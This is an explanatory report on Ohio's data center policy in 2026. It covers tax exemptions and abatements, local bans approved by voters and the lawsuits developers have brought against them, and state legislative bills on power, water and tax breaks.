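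Factories that make equipment for data centers may offer more lasting work. JobsOhio, the private nonprofit that leads the state's economic development, described several to lawmakers (Cooper, 2026, *JobsOhio Testimony*). Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, plans up to 730 new jobs in Ohio, more than 500 of them in Ironton, on the Ohio River. Accelevation, near Dayton, has grown from 300 employees to more than 1,100. These gains are substantial, but a town does not need its own data center to attract such a factory, since Vertiv, for example, sells to customers in more than 130 countries.

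### The state sales tax exemption

Ohio has a 5.75% state sales tax, and counties and transit agencies add their own. Since 2013, the state has been able to waive these taxes on data center equipment and building materials. To qualify under *Section 122.175* of the Ohio Revised Code, companies at a site must invest at least $100 million and pay employees there at least $1.5 million a year, enough for 20 people earning $75,000 each. They now have three years to make the investment.

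The state's early agreements often waived the full tax for up to 40 years, according to Mihalik (2026), the director of the Ohio Department of Development. More recent agreements generally waive half of it for 10 to 15 years. None of them caps the dollar amount waived, so the cost rises with a company's spending.

News 5 Cleveland reported the 2024 costs below, and Signal Ohio (2026) the 2025 ones. Both used figures from the state's tax department.

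| Year | State tax waived | Local tax waived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $555 million | $167 million | $722 million |
| 2025 | Nearly $1.6 billion | $446 million | About $2 billion |

The department had forecast that the exemption would cost the state only $136 million in 2025, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*. At a 5.75% rate, waiving $1.6 billion in tax means companies bought nearly $28 billion of equipment and materials tax-free in one year. The exemption also covers replacement servers and chips, which companies buy every few years.

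Amazon's 2014 agreement shows how the state lost track of the cost of its tax exemptions. *Why are Ohio kids paying for data centers?* (2026), by Policy Matters Ohio with the watchdog group Good Jobs First, reports that officials expected to waive $77 million in taxes on a $1.1 billion investment, or 7%. Amazon has since raised its planned investment to $23 billion. At 7%, the exemption would be worth $1.6 billion, about 21 times the original estimate. The increase did not require separate approval, and the agreement lasts until 2055.

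Policy Matters Ohio, which opposes the exemption, calculates that traditional public schools could have received $374 million, or $262 per student, of the state tax waived in 2025. It assumes that lawmakers would have given schools their usual share and that companies would have bought the same equipment in Ohio without the tax break.

### Does the exemption pay for itself?

At a legislative hearing in June, Google representative Liz Schwab called the rising cost a sign of Ohio's success at attracting the industry (Evans, 2026, *Big tech defends data centers before Ohio lawmakers*). She cited the Ohio Chamber's estimate that every dollar of incentives brings in $2.10 of other tax revenue.

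The estimate covers 2017 to 2024, before the exemption's cost jumped. The exemption cost $2.5 billion over those eight years, according to the Chamber's study, and about $2 billion in 2025 alone. Data centers paid more than $1 billion in state and local taxes in 2024, exceeding the $722 million waived that year. Their tax payments would have had to nearly triple in 2025 to keep up with the exemption's cost. Saurav Roychoudhury, who co-wrote the study, told Jackson that the $2.10 figure would also be lower without construction jobs.

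The larger uncertainty is how many data centers would have come anyway. In Georgia, a study found that 70% would have, according to Bryden (2026), in *Testimony to the Select Committee on Data Centers*. If the same were true in Ohio, and the Chamber's ratio includes taxes from every data center that received the exemption, only 30% of the revenue would be a result of the tax break:

$2.10 × 30% = $0.63 for each dollar waived

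On the same assumptions, the exemption breaks even only if about 48% of the investment would not have come without it. Ohio law requires officials to find that the exemption is "a major factor" in a company's decision, but it keeps the financial information companies submit confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check that finding.

Supporters of Ohio's sales tax exemption for data centers reply that the state has to compete. Fortune (2026) reported that thirty-eight states offer some form of sales tax break for data centers. Tiffany Hollis, the mayor of Johnstown, is skeptical of large technology companies but told lawmakers that local governments need the exemption to attract investors.

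A tax break could decide between two equally good sites. It is less likely to make up for a lack of electricity, and sites with enough power are scarce. According to Jackson, an executive who oversees Microsoft's North American data centers said in 2024 that he could not think of a site the company had chosen because of tax incentives. His statement is persuasive because Microsoft benefits from the incentives and so has a reason to defend them.

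Governor Mike DeWine's freeze on new exemptions does not affect existing agreements. Lawmakers were still debating the incentives in late November, according to *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers* (Payne, 2026).

### Property tax breaks and payments to schools

Cities can offer a separate tax break, called an abatement, on the value of new buildings but not the land. It can cover up to 100% of the buildings' value for up to 15 years, or 30 years for a megaproject, according to the City of New Albany's *City Finances*. In return, a company may agree to make payments in lieu of taxes, negotiated sums that replace some of the lost revenue.

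Schools have the most at stake because they receive most of Ohio's property tax. Ohio has no local property tax on business equipment, so data centers owe none on their servers, even without an abatement. Loudoun County, Virginia, the center of the US data center industry, does tax that equipment and budgeted nearly $800 million from it for fiscal 2026, according to Bryden. In Ohio, a city that fully abates the buildings can tax little except the land.

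Some local officials see these deals as a chance to improve towns that investors have ignored. Frank DeBrosse, then vice mayor of Piqua, said the city had "yearned for someone to take a chance on us," WHIO reported. Meta had pledged $8 million for fire trucks, police cars and other emergency equipment. Residents who pay for local services may see the deals differently. In Jerome Township, local police and firefighters serve two Amazon data centers that will pay no property tax for years, a township trustee told Signal Ohio.

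### What Trenton agreed to

Trenton's council approved a tax agreement in July 2026 that gives the developer Prologis a 75% abatement on its data center buildings for 15 years. The 250 MW project includes four buildings and a substation on 140 acres, according to WYSO (2026). Four months after the council approved the agreement, the city's voters banned new data centers of that size.

Trenton's finance director valued the data center's buildings at $233 million. The city's tax abatement cuts the taxable amount to about $58 million, or $68 million with the land, according to WYSU's *Trenton approves 15-year tax abatement for data center* (2026). Prologis expects the project to bring 120 jobs with a combined payroll of $9 million.

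| Recipient | Property tax per year during the abatement | Property tax per year afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Edgewood City Schools | $824,000 | $3 million |
| City of Trenton | $513,000 | $1.87 million |
| Total | $1.34 million | $4.87 million |

The abatement is therefore worth about $3.53 million a year to Prologis, or $53 million over 15 years if property values and tax rates stay the same. That is about $442,000 for each of 120 jobs, not counting the up-front payments in the agreement.

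If Prologis would have built in Trenton anyway, the city and its schools gave up $53 million. If the abatement persuaded the company to come, they gained $20 million over 15 years and a larger income after that. The school district says revenue from an Amazon data center under construction will help it avoid a large deficit projected for 2031 (Carreon, 2026, *Edgewood Schools says a Trenton data center would bring in millions*).

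Amazon therefore appears to be the company that will use the Prologis buildings. If it can use its statewide sales tax exemption there, the state will lose $57.5 million on every $1 billion of equipment, which is more than the whole 15-year abatement costs Trenton and its schools.

Other cities gave companies more generous terms. Sidney approved a 30-year, 100% tax abatement for an Amazon project with a promised 75 jobs and a $6.75 million payroll, according to Jackson and the Dayton Daily News' *Sidney council approves tax abatement for Amazon ‘megaproject’*. The abatement is worth an estimated $180 million to $350 million, and Amazon will pay the city $50 million over 15 years. After subtracting those payments, the subsidy comes to between $1.7 million and $4 million per promised job.

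Sidney Mayor Mike Barhorst expects Amazon to create as many as ten times the jobs it promised there, and says the city can take back the incentives if the company creates fewer than 75. Nathan Jensen, a University of Texas professor who studies these agreements, told Jackson that governments often fail to enforce such penalties or later weaken them. Amazon exceeded its original hiring commitments in Ohio about fivefold, according to Cooper. Its planned investment grew much faster, about twentyfold.

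### New Albany's experience

New Albany has had data centers since 2010 and now has about 40. The city depends mainly on a 2% income tax, which would raise little from data centers because they have so few employees. Officials therefore set a minimum payment. To keep its tax abatement, a data center must provide about as much revenue as an office or factory campus of similar size. Income tax, special property charges and other payments count toward that minimum, and the company pays any shortfall in cash.

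According to the city, one company's data centers provided as much revenue in 2024 as a $178 million payroll would have:

$178 million × 2% = $3.56 million

Special charges on data centers brought in about $10 million in 2024. *The daunting economic decision on data centers* (Brown, 2026) reports that this was equivalent to nearly a fifth of the city's general fund revenue. Part of the money repays loans for infrastructure in the business park, and the rest supports parks and other public projects. The city says the steady income helped it earn the highest possible credit rating.

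Schools have benefited too, mainly because data center companies drove up the taxable value of land. In 2019, New Albany expected Google's site to bring the local school district about $33,000 that year and more than $500,000 a year once complete, even with a full property tax abatement on the building. Jennifer Chrysler, the city's development director, told Brown that data center revenue had helped school districts avoid asking voters for new property taxes for years.

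This is good evidence that data centers can strengthen a city's finances, but the minimum payment replaces only the tax that office or factory workers would have paid, not their wages or their spending at local businesses. The city's accounts also leave out the sales tax the state waives and any increase in electricity bills elsewhere in Ohio.

Few towns could copy New Albany, a wealthy suburb where one developer assembled thousands of acres and AEP built heavy transmission lines. Matt Heyrman, a Lucas County development official, told Jackson that no place in northwestern Ohio has comparable land. Chrysler does not claim every town would have the same experience. A small town with less land and electricity can still demand a minimum payment, but it has less to offer in return.

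New Albany itself has also accepted much less favorable terms. For a later $3.5 billion Amazon campus with 105 promised jobs, the city agreed to minimum payments of $352,750 a year, rising to $1.1 million by 2031, Data Center Frontier reported. Amazon received a full abatement for 15 years and a 75% abatement for another 15.

### What a town gives up with a ban

When Ashville's voters rejected the EdgeConneX campus, they gave up the $35 million to $50 million the company had offered the village in 2025 toward sewer upgrades required by environmental regulators. Village administrator Bert Cline estimated that without the money, each household would have to pay about $127 a month, Signal Ohio reported. That is several times what the jump in capacity prices added to a typical electric bill, and rejecting the campus will not lower those prices.

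Granville had no offer from a developer. A town in that position gives up the chance of a future agreement when it bans data centers. That chance is worth almost nothing unless the town has enough land and power to attract a developer, in which case Trenton's $1.34 million a year is a reasonable example of what it might turn down.

Barhorst argues that a town's electricity bills will rise wherever in Ohio companies build data centers, so the town may as well take the revenue. This makes sense for one small town, whose decision will barely change demand on the regional grid. The argument is weaker for the whole state, because if many towns refuse, companies may build less in the region or more slowly.

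Supporters of data centers also warn that bans drive away other investors. Hollis told lawmakers that a data center moratorium would only help communities outside Ohio. Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, has argued that welcoming data centers attracts jobs in manufacturing, health care and cybersecurity. A ban could make some companies wonder what voters will prohibit next. But a limit on data centers does not stop a factory or hospital from opening, and none of the speakers CityBeat quoted named one that had stayed away because of a moratorium. Jensen said suppliers tend not to move near data centers, so a town is unlikely to lose a cluster of related businesses by refusing one.

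Voters can still repeal a charter ban if a company offers better terms. The company might choose another site rather than wait for an election, but to build where the ban applies, it will have to make an offer good enough to win a public vote.

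## What have the local bans stopped, and what lies beyond their reach?

By early December 2026, only one developer, Vantage, had publicly dropped a plan because of a ban approved in November. Most of the other projects were in court, under construction or in doubt. The bans cover only land inside a city or village, and most exempt data centers of 25 MW or less. They also may not stop a company that already has permits or contracts. Trenton's developer has taken that question to federal court.

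| Place | Project | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Vantage data center | Dropped "as proposed" |
| Sunbury | Possible Amazon data center | Unclear |
| Granville | None | Nothing to stop |
| Piqua | Meta data center | City signed agreements before the vote; effect of the ban unclear |
| Pataskala | Aligned data center | Council refused it; Aligned asked a judge to review the refusal |
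| Trenton | Four-building Prologis campus for Amazon | Under construction; Prologis is suing the city |
| Outside Trenton | 18-building Amazon campus | Beyond the city's ban, but possibly covered by a new township ban |
| Ashville | EdgeConneX campus | Voters rejected it after construction began |

### Oregon, Sunbury and Granville

In September, the mayor of Oregon, a city near Toledo, put the Vantage plan on hold until residents had voted, according to The Blade's *Oregon mayor puts data center plan on hold pending November vote* (2026). After the ban passed, Vantage said that "this opportunity will not move forward as proposed." AIStockWire attributes the statement to a November 5 report by the Toledo television station 13abc.

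The words "as proposed" leave Vantage free to return with a much smaller building or to look for land outside the city. Even so, this is the clearest case of a ban stopping a project. The mayor's pause may have helped by giving Vantage less reason to spend money on a site it might lose.

Sunbury's ban is a new section of the city charter headed "Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center," 1808Delaware reported. Residents aimed it at a possible Amazon project, whose fate was still unclear after the vote, according to Rogelberg. If Amazon had no permit or pending application by November, it would have little basis for claiming a right to build there.

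Granville had no data center project to stop. Its ban may still keep developers from considering the village, but there is no way to count any proposals it prevents.

### Piqua and Pataskala

Piqua had signed development and utility agreements for Meta's project before the vote. In August 2026, Meta's promise of a $1 billion investment was still conditional "upon the project moving forward," according to WHIO's *Meta revealed as company behind proposed Piqua data center* (2026).

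It is unclear whether the ban applies to that project. Even if the agreements protect the buildings that Meta has proposed, they may not cover later additions that the city never approved. Some opponents already expected an expansion when they planned legal action in June, according to WHIO's *Community group planning to take legal action over Piqua data center plans* (2026).

Pataskala's council refused Aligned's project before the ban existed, and in September Aligned asked a judge to review that decision. If the judge upholds the refusal, Aligned would have to apply again, and the ban would block a new application for a large data center. If the judge finds that the council should have approved the project, Aligned can argue that the city must apply the rules in force when the company applied.

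### Trenton's two Amazon projects

Prologis is building a 250 MW campus called Project Mila in Trenton's industrial park. It plans to finish the first building in 2028 and all four by 2029, according to Baxtel's directory entry *Prologis*. The city agreed to sell Prologis the land in spring 2024, but most residents did not find out until the sale closed in fall 2025, according to WYSU's *Backdoor deal or business as usual?* (2026).

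Trenton changed its zoning in 2025 to allow data centers in the industrial district. On December 16 of that year, the city gave Prologis a zoning certificate, which the company calls a "formal determination" that it could use the land for a data center. A resident appealed the site plan's approval in April 2026 and lost in June. Prologis says the city continued to issue permits during the appeal.

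On November 9, six days after the vote, lawyers for residents demanded that the city revoke the certificate. Prologis sued Trenton in federal court on November 12, according to *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026). The company argues that the charter amendment is unconstitutional and cannot apply to a "vested, permitted and substantially constructed project" on which it has spent more than $42 million. The city said it would defend the suit and was still reviewing the residents' demand. *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban* (Nissley, 2026) reported that lawyers for Trenton taxpayers reject the company's position. *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (Knobel, 2026) reported that construction was continuing.

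"Substantially constructed" looks like an exaggeration. In August, crews were still moving earth, and the first building is not due for more than a year. The $42 million is about 18% of the city finance director's $233 million valuation of the buildings, and it includes costs other than construction. But Prologis does not need a nearly finished campus to win. It probably has the stronger case because it has a zoning certificate, an approved site plan and a large investment that it made while the city was still issuing permits. Even Barry Blankenship, who led the petition, expected the ban to stop only later projects.

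The residents' best argument may be that the amendment prohibits construction, and most of the construction has not happened yet. They could also argue that Prologis knew about the petition in July and chose to keep spending. That argument would not undo earlier approvals, but it could weaken the company's claim to money it spent later. The city has not revoked the certificate or stopped the work, so it could ask the judge to dismiss the suit as premature.

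Trenton is an awkward defender of the ban because it sold Prologis the land and gave the company a tax abatement, and its council tried to keep the measure off the ballot. The city could offer to settle by agreeing that the ban does not apply to Project Mila. Defending the residents' position is financially risky. If Trenton revoked the certificate and a court later ordered it to repay $42 million, that would equal about 82 years of the $513,000 in annual property tax the city expects from the project during the abatement.

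Trenton's ban does not apply to Amazon's planned 18-building campus, which is outside the city limits. The city had planned to annex the land, but annexation would now bring the campus under the ban. The ban therefore gives Amazon a strong reason to stay outside Trenton. Rogelberg reported that organizers hoped for at least that result.

Township officials may have closed part of that gap. On December 7, the trustees of St. Clair Township, also in Butler County, voted to ban data centers. According to *St. Clair Township trustees vote to ban data centers* (Barrier, 2026), the decision could stop a large Amazon development. That development may be the same 18-building campus. If so, the two bans together would cover land that neither could cover alone.

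### Ashville's unfinished dispute

Ashville's voters rejected one council resolution but did not ban large data centers from the village. The resolution set out preliminary terms with EdgeConneX, and only four of its provisions were binding, according to Court News Ohio's *Village Must Submit Data Center Referendum to County Board of Elections*. One required the company to pay $50,000 to $100,000 for the village's professional advisers, and another exempted the project from the village's moratorium.

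Losing the exemption may matter little, because that moratorium has since ended. EdgeConneX had also begun construction before the vote, and rejecting the terms does not necessarily cancel permits the company already has. Its next steps depend on which approvals it still needs. The company planned to ask the Ohio Power Siting Board, a state agency, for permission to build its gas plant, a decision village voters do not control. The council could also negotiate new terms, although residents might demand another referendum.

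### Boundaries and the 25-megawatt threshold

Even if a city bans data centers, noise, diesel exhaust and truck traffic from a large one nearby can still reach its residents, while most of the local tax revenue goes to governments outside the city. This could happen if a data center were built just outside Trenton.

Developers may also divide their projects to stay within the 25-megawatt limit. Trenton's four-building campus will average more than 62 MW per building, so it would need at least ten buildings to keep each one within the limit. Whether this works would depend on whether a charter measures each building separately or the site as a whole. A court could also treat several connected buildings with one owner and one substation as a single data center.

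The bans do not shut down existing data centers. Expanding an older one past 25 MW may be harder, depending on whether the city treats the expansion as new construction.

### Vested rights

A vested right lets an owner finish a project under the rules that applied when the right began. Without it, a city could approve a building, wait for the owner to spend millions of dollars and then forbid the building. Some states grant the right only after substantial construction, while others grant it once the owner has filed a complete application.

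Ohio developers argue that their rights begin with the application. K-Nova II relies on that rule in a case before the Ohio Supreme Court against Commercial Point, a village south of Columbus, according to Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court*. By the company's account, events moved quickly:

- **April 1, 2026:** K-Nova submitted its site plan and paid a fee of about $534,000.
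- **April 2:** The village's zoning administrator certified the application as complete and in line with the code.
- **April 29:** The village sent a letter listing deficiencies, which K-Nova calls "contrived." The company responded the next day.
- **May 4:** The council passed an 18-month moratorium that covered all data center applications, including complete ones.
- **May 8:** The village said it would refund the fee. K-Nova refused the money.

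If K-Nova's account is accurate, its claim is strong because it applied more than a month before the moratorium and a village official had found the application complete. The company is asking the court to order the village to process the plan and vote on it, not to approve the data center.

The facts are less clear in Urbana, northeast of Dayton, where the New York developer Thor Equities wants to build a 460,000-square-foot data center. Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities files federal lawsuit against Urbana over data center project* puts the site at about 230 acres. In April 2025, the city annexed the land and changed its zoning to allow data centers. It approved a tax abatement in November. Thor submitted a site plan in February 2026, but the zoning appeals board soon rejected it. The council passed a 12-month moratorium in March, then removed data centers from the zoning district's permitted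 uses on June 16.

Thor sued days later. It says that it has spent more than $19 million and that Ohio law bars a city from banning a use that was legal when the developer applied (WYSO, *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers*, 2026). Voters added their own ban in November (Martinez-Smiley, *Across Southwest Ohio, voters pushed back against data centers*, 2026).

Urbana's best response may be that its board rejected the site plan before the rules changed. If the board had a valid reason, such as a missing document or a failure to meet the code, Thor may never have gained a right to build. Otherwise, the city would have trouble using its own mistake to defeat the company's claim.

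Some cities avoid this dispute by judging each application under the rules in force when it was filed. On November 12, planners in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, approved a data center because its developers had applied before the city tightened its zoning in October, Giella reported.

### Contracts

The contracts clause of the US Constitution bars states from passing laws "impairing the obligation of contracts." It also limits cities and the charter amendments that their voters approve. To decide whether a new law violates the clause, courts generally ask whether it substantially weakens an existing contract and, if so, whether it is a reasonable way to serve a legitimate public purpose.

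Among the places with new bans, Piqua is the most likely to face such a claim. Meta could argue that the city's development and utility agreements assumed a large data center, and that the ban makes them worthless. The city could reply that a promise to provide water or roads does not include a promise never to change its land-use rules. The outcome would depend on what Piqua promised and whether the agreements address later changes in the law.

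Prologis's tax agreement with Trenton gives it a weaker argument than its permits do, because a tax discount on a building does not by itself guarantee permission to construct it. EdgeConneX has an even weaker case in Ashville, because most of its terms with the village were not binding.

### Takings

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. The owner usually has a strong claim if the regulation removes all economically viable use of the land. When only some of the value is lost, courts weigh the size of the loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the restriction.

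This argument would probably be hard to make against most of Ohio's bans. An owner who cannot build a large data center can often still farm the land, build a warehouse on it or sell it to a manufacturer. The land may be worth much less than a data center company would have paid, but the Constitution does not guarantee an owner the most profitable use. A developer that bought land after the city had approved a data center would have a better claim than one that only hoped for approval.

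K-Nova's land is unusual because its zoning allows only data centers. The company says the moratorium leaves it with expensive property that it cannot legally develop. The village could answer that the moratorium only delays development for 18 months, and that the village could rezone the land for other uses. A permanent ban on the same property would be much harder to defend.

A company that proves a vested right may win permission to build, while one that proves a taking usually wins money. A small city could therefore keep its ban but owe more than it can easily pay.

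In several federal suits, developers elsewhere also accuse cities and counties of writing moratoriums to target their projects, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. They say this denies them due process, the constitutional protection against arbitrary or unfair government action. A citywide ban on large data centers looks less targeted than a rule for one site, but a developer can argue that the difference means little if the city has only one proposed data center.

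### Why Hill County backed down

In May 2026, commissioners in Hill County, a rural county in North Texas, voted three to two for a one-year moratorium on new data centers outside its cities. RCM Hill, a developer with contracts to buy more than 800 acres, sued for $100 million on May 27. In early June, the commissioners unanimously repealed the moratorium and replaced it with a checklist for developers, according to Goldenstein in The Texas Tribune.

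RCM Hill claimed that the moratorium had made its right to buy the land worthless. It brought takings, due process and contract claims, but its most important argument in Texas was that the county had no power to pass a moratorium. Texas counties have only the powers that state law or the state constitution gives them, and RCM Hill said neither allowed a moratorium. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises developers, treats the repeal as a sign that the argument was sound. A quick repeal is weaker evidence than a court ruling, because a rural county may back down from a $100 million suit even if it expects to win.

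That argument would be weaker against an Ohio city, because Ohio cities get their home-rule powers directly from the state constitution. Prologis can still object to how Trenton's ban affects its property, but it would have trouble showing that the city has no authority over data centers.

Ohio townships are closer to Texas counties because both depend on powers granted by the state. But Ohio law lets townships adopt zoning, while Texas counties typically cannot block development. A developer challenging St. Clair Township would therefore have reason to check whether the trustees followed the state's zoning procedures.

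Trenton's council would also have fewer options than Hill County's commissioners if it faced an expensive lawsuit. The commissioners could repeal what they had passed, as Lordstown's council did with its ban in 2025. Trenton's ban is in the city charter, so only voters can repeal it. The council could settle with one developer, but the ban would still apply to everyone else.

Large lawsuits do not always make local governments back down. Monroe Township, New Jersey, banned data centers in April 2026, and officials denied an application from Hexa Builders for a one-million-square-foot site. Hexa sued for $300 million in June, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The township moved the case to federal court and asked the court to dismiss it. Other towns in southern New Jersey continued to consider and pass bans, the Inquirer reported.

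### Do bans reduce construction or move it?

A single town's ban probably moves a project elsewhere more often than it prevents it from being built. Bans across a region are more likely to slow construction, because developers run out of sites that have both electricity and local permission. A month is too short to see where Ohio's affected projects will go, so the evidence comes mostly from earlier restrictions and other states.

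When AEP Ohio halted new connections in Columbus in 2023, developers turned to places such as Wilmington and Ashville, where voters have now rejected data center projects too. The halt limited electricity and was not a ban, but it shows that companies will look elsewhere in Ohio when they cannot build where they prefer.

In Texas, 12% of existing data centers are in unincorporated areas, where counties have little power to stop them. Almost half of the planned ones would be built there, according to Goldenstein. Developers may be avoiding cities with stricter rules, but unincorporated areas also have more large, undeveloped sites, so the figures do not show how much of the shift is due to regulation.

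Hill County's top official, Shane Brassell, said some "less desirable" projects left the county after it passed the moratorium. He had an interest in calling the policy a success, and his account doesn't establish whether those companies built elsewhere. Still, the episode suggests that even a short moratorium can drive away developers whose plans are at an early stage.

Local opposition can stop a data center without a ban. In Monterey Park, California, the developer HMC Capital abandoned its plans in spring 2026, before voters approved a permanent ban in June, according to The Real Deal's *Data center developers ousted from Monterey Park as voters approve permanent ban* (2026). Counting every abandoned project in a town with a ban would therefore exaggerate the bans' effect.

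The November votes leave plenty of construction in Ohio unaffected. New Albany, for example, was not among the 18 communities that voted, so companies with land and power there can continue to build. But developers looking for a new site have fewer choices than they had a year ago.

Where a project moves also affects what Ohioans gain from stopping it. If Vantage takes the Oregon project to another Ohio town, the new neighbors will get the noise and the tax revenue, but the project's electricity demand will stay in the same PJM capacity auction. If Vantage builds a few miles north in Michigan, most of which is outside PJM, Ohio households could avoid some of the pressure on capacity prices.

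## What have Ohio's lawmakers and candidates done?

Unlike towns, state lawmakers can set rules for data centers everywhere in Ohio. By late November 2026 they had held 20 hours of hearings and debated several bills, but had not enacted any of the limits they discussed. Two laws they passed in 2025 weakened residents' position. The state budget made it harder to force local referendums, and an energy law let on-site gas plants skip public hearings. Voters have since elected a governor who wants strict conditions on new data centers, though she will need the legislature for most of them.

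### The hearings

A joint House and Senate panel, usually called the Select Committee on Data Centers, first met on May 27, led by two Republicans, Representative Adam Holmes and Senator Brian Chavez. Its task was to create a statewide policy, according to *Ohio's Joint Data Center Committee Holds 20 Hours of Testimony* (Fortney, 2026), an article on the Senate's website. The first day's witnesses were the utility regulator, the Consumers' Counsel, other state agencies, PJM and the industry's Data Center Coalition, according to the witness list in the Ohio House's *Select Committee on Data Centers Committee Meeting* (2026).

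The public had one hearing, on June 1. More than 100 Ohioans submitted testimony, and many asked for a moratorium, according to *Lawmakers hear data center opposition* (Evans, 2026). Seven lawmakers listened for more than four hours to several dozen witnesses, some as young as 12, WYSU reported. Most opposed data centers, objecting to the demand for power and water, the tax breaks, and the nondisclosure agreements that local officials had signed. Nikki Gerber of Conserve Ohio told the panel there were "too many unanswered questions."

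Three days later, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft testified for hours, but committee members said afterward that they still lacked some answers, according to WYSU's *Questions left unanswered after big tech hearing on data centers in Ohio* (2026). The lobbyists referred some complaints to utilities, regulators or local governments. Google's Liz Schwab said local officials have "all the local control and authority" to decide whether a project goes ahead. That is a fair description of zoning, but towns don't control the state sales tax or electricity prices.

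Groups with different interests also asked lawmakers to protect local decisions. The Ohio Mayors Alliance, which represents the mayors of the state's 30 largest cities, supported home rule (McCarthy, 2026, *Select Joint Committee on Data Centers*). The free-market Buckeye Institute supports data centers but wanted limits on nondisclosure agreements. It also asked the state not to make eminent domain (taking private land in return for payment) a standard tool for building them (Lawson, 2026, *Getting Data Center Policy Right*).

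Fortney writes that the hearings "dispelled the rumors," but the article lists no formal findings or recommendations. Fortney also writes that the panel's work would continue through House Bill 646.

### The main bills

| Measure | What it would do or did | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget provision | End the sales tax exemption for data centers | Passed, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed it |
| House Bill 15 (2025) | Give on-site gas power a 45-day review without hearings | Law |
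| House Bill 646 | Set rules on power costs, water and tax breaks | Stalled in the Senate since June 2026 |
| Senate Bill 374, from Bill Blessing (Republican) and Kent Smith (Democrat) | End new sales tax exemptions from October 1, 2027 | First hearing on November 17, 2026 |
| Senate Bill 294 | Make "clean energy security" state policy, with a test that wind and solar fail | Passed the Senate; awaiting a House vote in August 2026 |
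| Water reporting bill, from Christine Cockley and Crystal Lett (Democrats) | Require monthly and annual reports on water use | Introduced |

The water bill would also stop companies from using nondisclosure agreements to hide how much water they use, according to the Ohio House's *Ohio state representatives introduce bill to track data center water usage*. Ohio has no statewide requirement to report those figures.

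House Bill 646 originally proposed a study commission, and the House approved it 97–0 on March 18, according to the Ohio Township Association's *House Bill 646* (2026). On June 9 a Senate committee replaced the proposal with a broad set of regulations that lawmakers hoped to pass within 48 hours.

The new version would have put data centers in their own electric rate class, so that they would pay for the power plants and lines that serve them. WCPO's *Ohio lawmakers take up sweeping data center regulations bill* reported that each utility would have had to submit proposed special terms for data centers to state regulators. AEP Ohio already has such terms, but only in its own territory. On water, the bill required either a closed-loop system or "best practices," which could have given companies considerable discretion over how to comply.

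The bill would also have capped local property tax abatements at 50%, below Trenton's 75% and Sidney's 100%. Nothing in its reported terms would have overridden a city's decision to refuse a developer.

### Why House Bill 646 failed

The bill failed because of the state sales tax exemption. In 2025 the legislature voted to end the exemption, partly to pay for an income tax cut. DeWine vetoed the repeal, writing that Ohio had to compete with other states for "technology jobs and capital investment," Signal Ohio reported.

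Overriding the governor's veto would take 60 votes in the House. House Speaker Matt Huffman, a Republican who opposes the exemption, put off an attempt in spring 2026 because several members would not commit, according to Mahoning Matters. *Lawmakers fail to reach data center deal* (Trau, 2026) reported that by June he considered an override impractical because labor unions opposed it and too few members would vote against them.

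House Bill 646 offered a compromise that cut new tax exemptions from 100% to 50%, or up to 75% for companies that built on old industrial sites or met certain conditions on their power supply, according to WYSU's *Ohio lawmakers introduce, may advance data center bill within 48 hours* (2026). But many House members would not vote for even a smaller tax break for companies worth billions of dollars, although they lacked the votes to repeal the existing exemption.

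The Ohio Senate sent the bill back to committee on June 10, according to its *Smith Statement on Delayed Data Center Legislation* (2026). *Tax dispute derails Ohio effort to regulate data centers* (Tomich, 2026) reports that the Senate had passed the bill, but the official statement is better evidence.

The dispute was over a small part of the money. Amazon, Meta and Google have exemptions for any facility they build in Ohio until at least 2055, 2056 and 2058, according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). Smith told Trau that even a full repeal would leave 76% of the market untouched because of those agreements. If he meant 76% of the tax waived, halving the exemption for everyone else would save:

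(100% − 76%) × 50% = 12% of the total

DeWine's freeze on new exemptions, which followed news reports about their cost, also leaves existing agreements in place. Chavez said of those agreements, "that cake is baked and half eaten." Lydia Mihalik, DeWine's development director, suggested that the state could try to renegotiate them, but said the companies would act in their own interest. The state has little to offer the companies because they already have the tax break.

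Senate Bill 374 is simpler than House Bill 646 because it deals only with the tax exemption. Smith also wants to recover money the state has already given up, which would be much harder to defend in court than ending new awards. Blessing told Sarah Donaldson of the Statehouse News Bureau that he expected reform eventually, but called the alliance of labor and business opposing it "very formidable." That alliance helps explain why the unpopular tax break has lasted so long even though legislative leaders of both parties criticize it.

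### The energy bill

On the day House Bill 646 stalled, the Senate voted 24 to 9 for Senate Bill 294. It would make it state policy to seek "affordable, reliable, and clean energy security" and would require energy sources to have a capacity factor of at least 50%, according to the journalist Marcus Baram. A capacity factor compares what a power plant produces with what it could produce if it ran at full output all the time. For a 100 MW plant over a year:

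100 MW × 8,760 hours = 876,000 MWh at full output

876,000 MWh × 50% = 438,000 MWh to pass the test

A typical American solar farm has a capacity factor of about 25% and a typical wind farm about 35%, so both would fail. Baram reported that only nuclear plants, wood-burning plants and some types of gas plant could realistically pass.

Critics say the bill uses a technical definition to exclude wind and solar just as data centers are driving up demand for power. Supporters say it is about energy security, and they are right that data centers need electricity at night and on still days. But a capacity factor is a poor test of cleanliness, since a gas plant that runs all day passes despite its carbon emissions. It is also a poor test of reliability, since a gas plant that runs only on the hottest afternoons to prevent shortages fails.

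Baram also wrote that the bill would count coal as clean energy, which seems to conflict with his own list of the plants that could meet its definition. The bill's effect would depend on how regulators and later laws used that definition, because a statement of state policy does not by itself stop anyone from building a solar farm.

### The call for a 12-month moratorium

Conserve Ohio wanted lawmakers to pass its 12-month halt before the session ended in December. Bills that have not passed by then expire, and sponsors have to start again with the new legislature in January.

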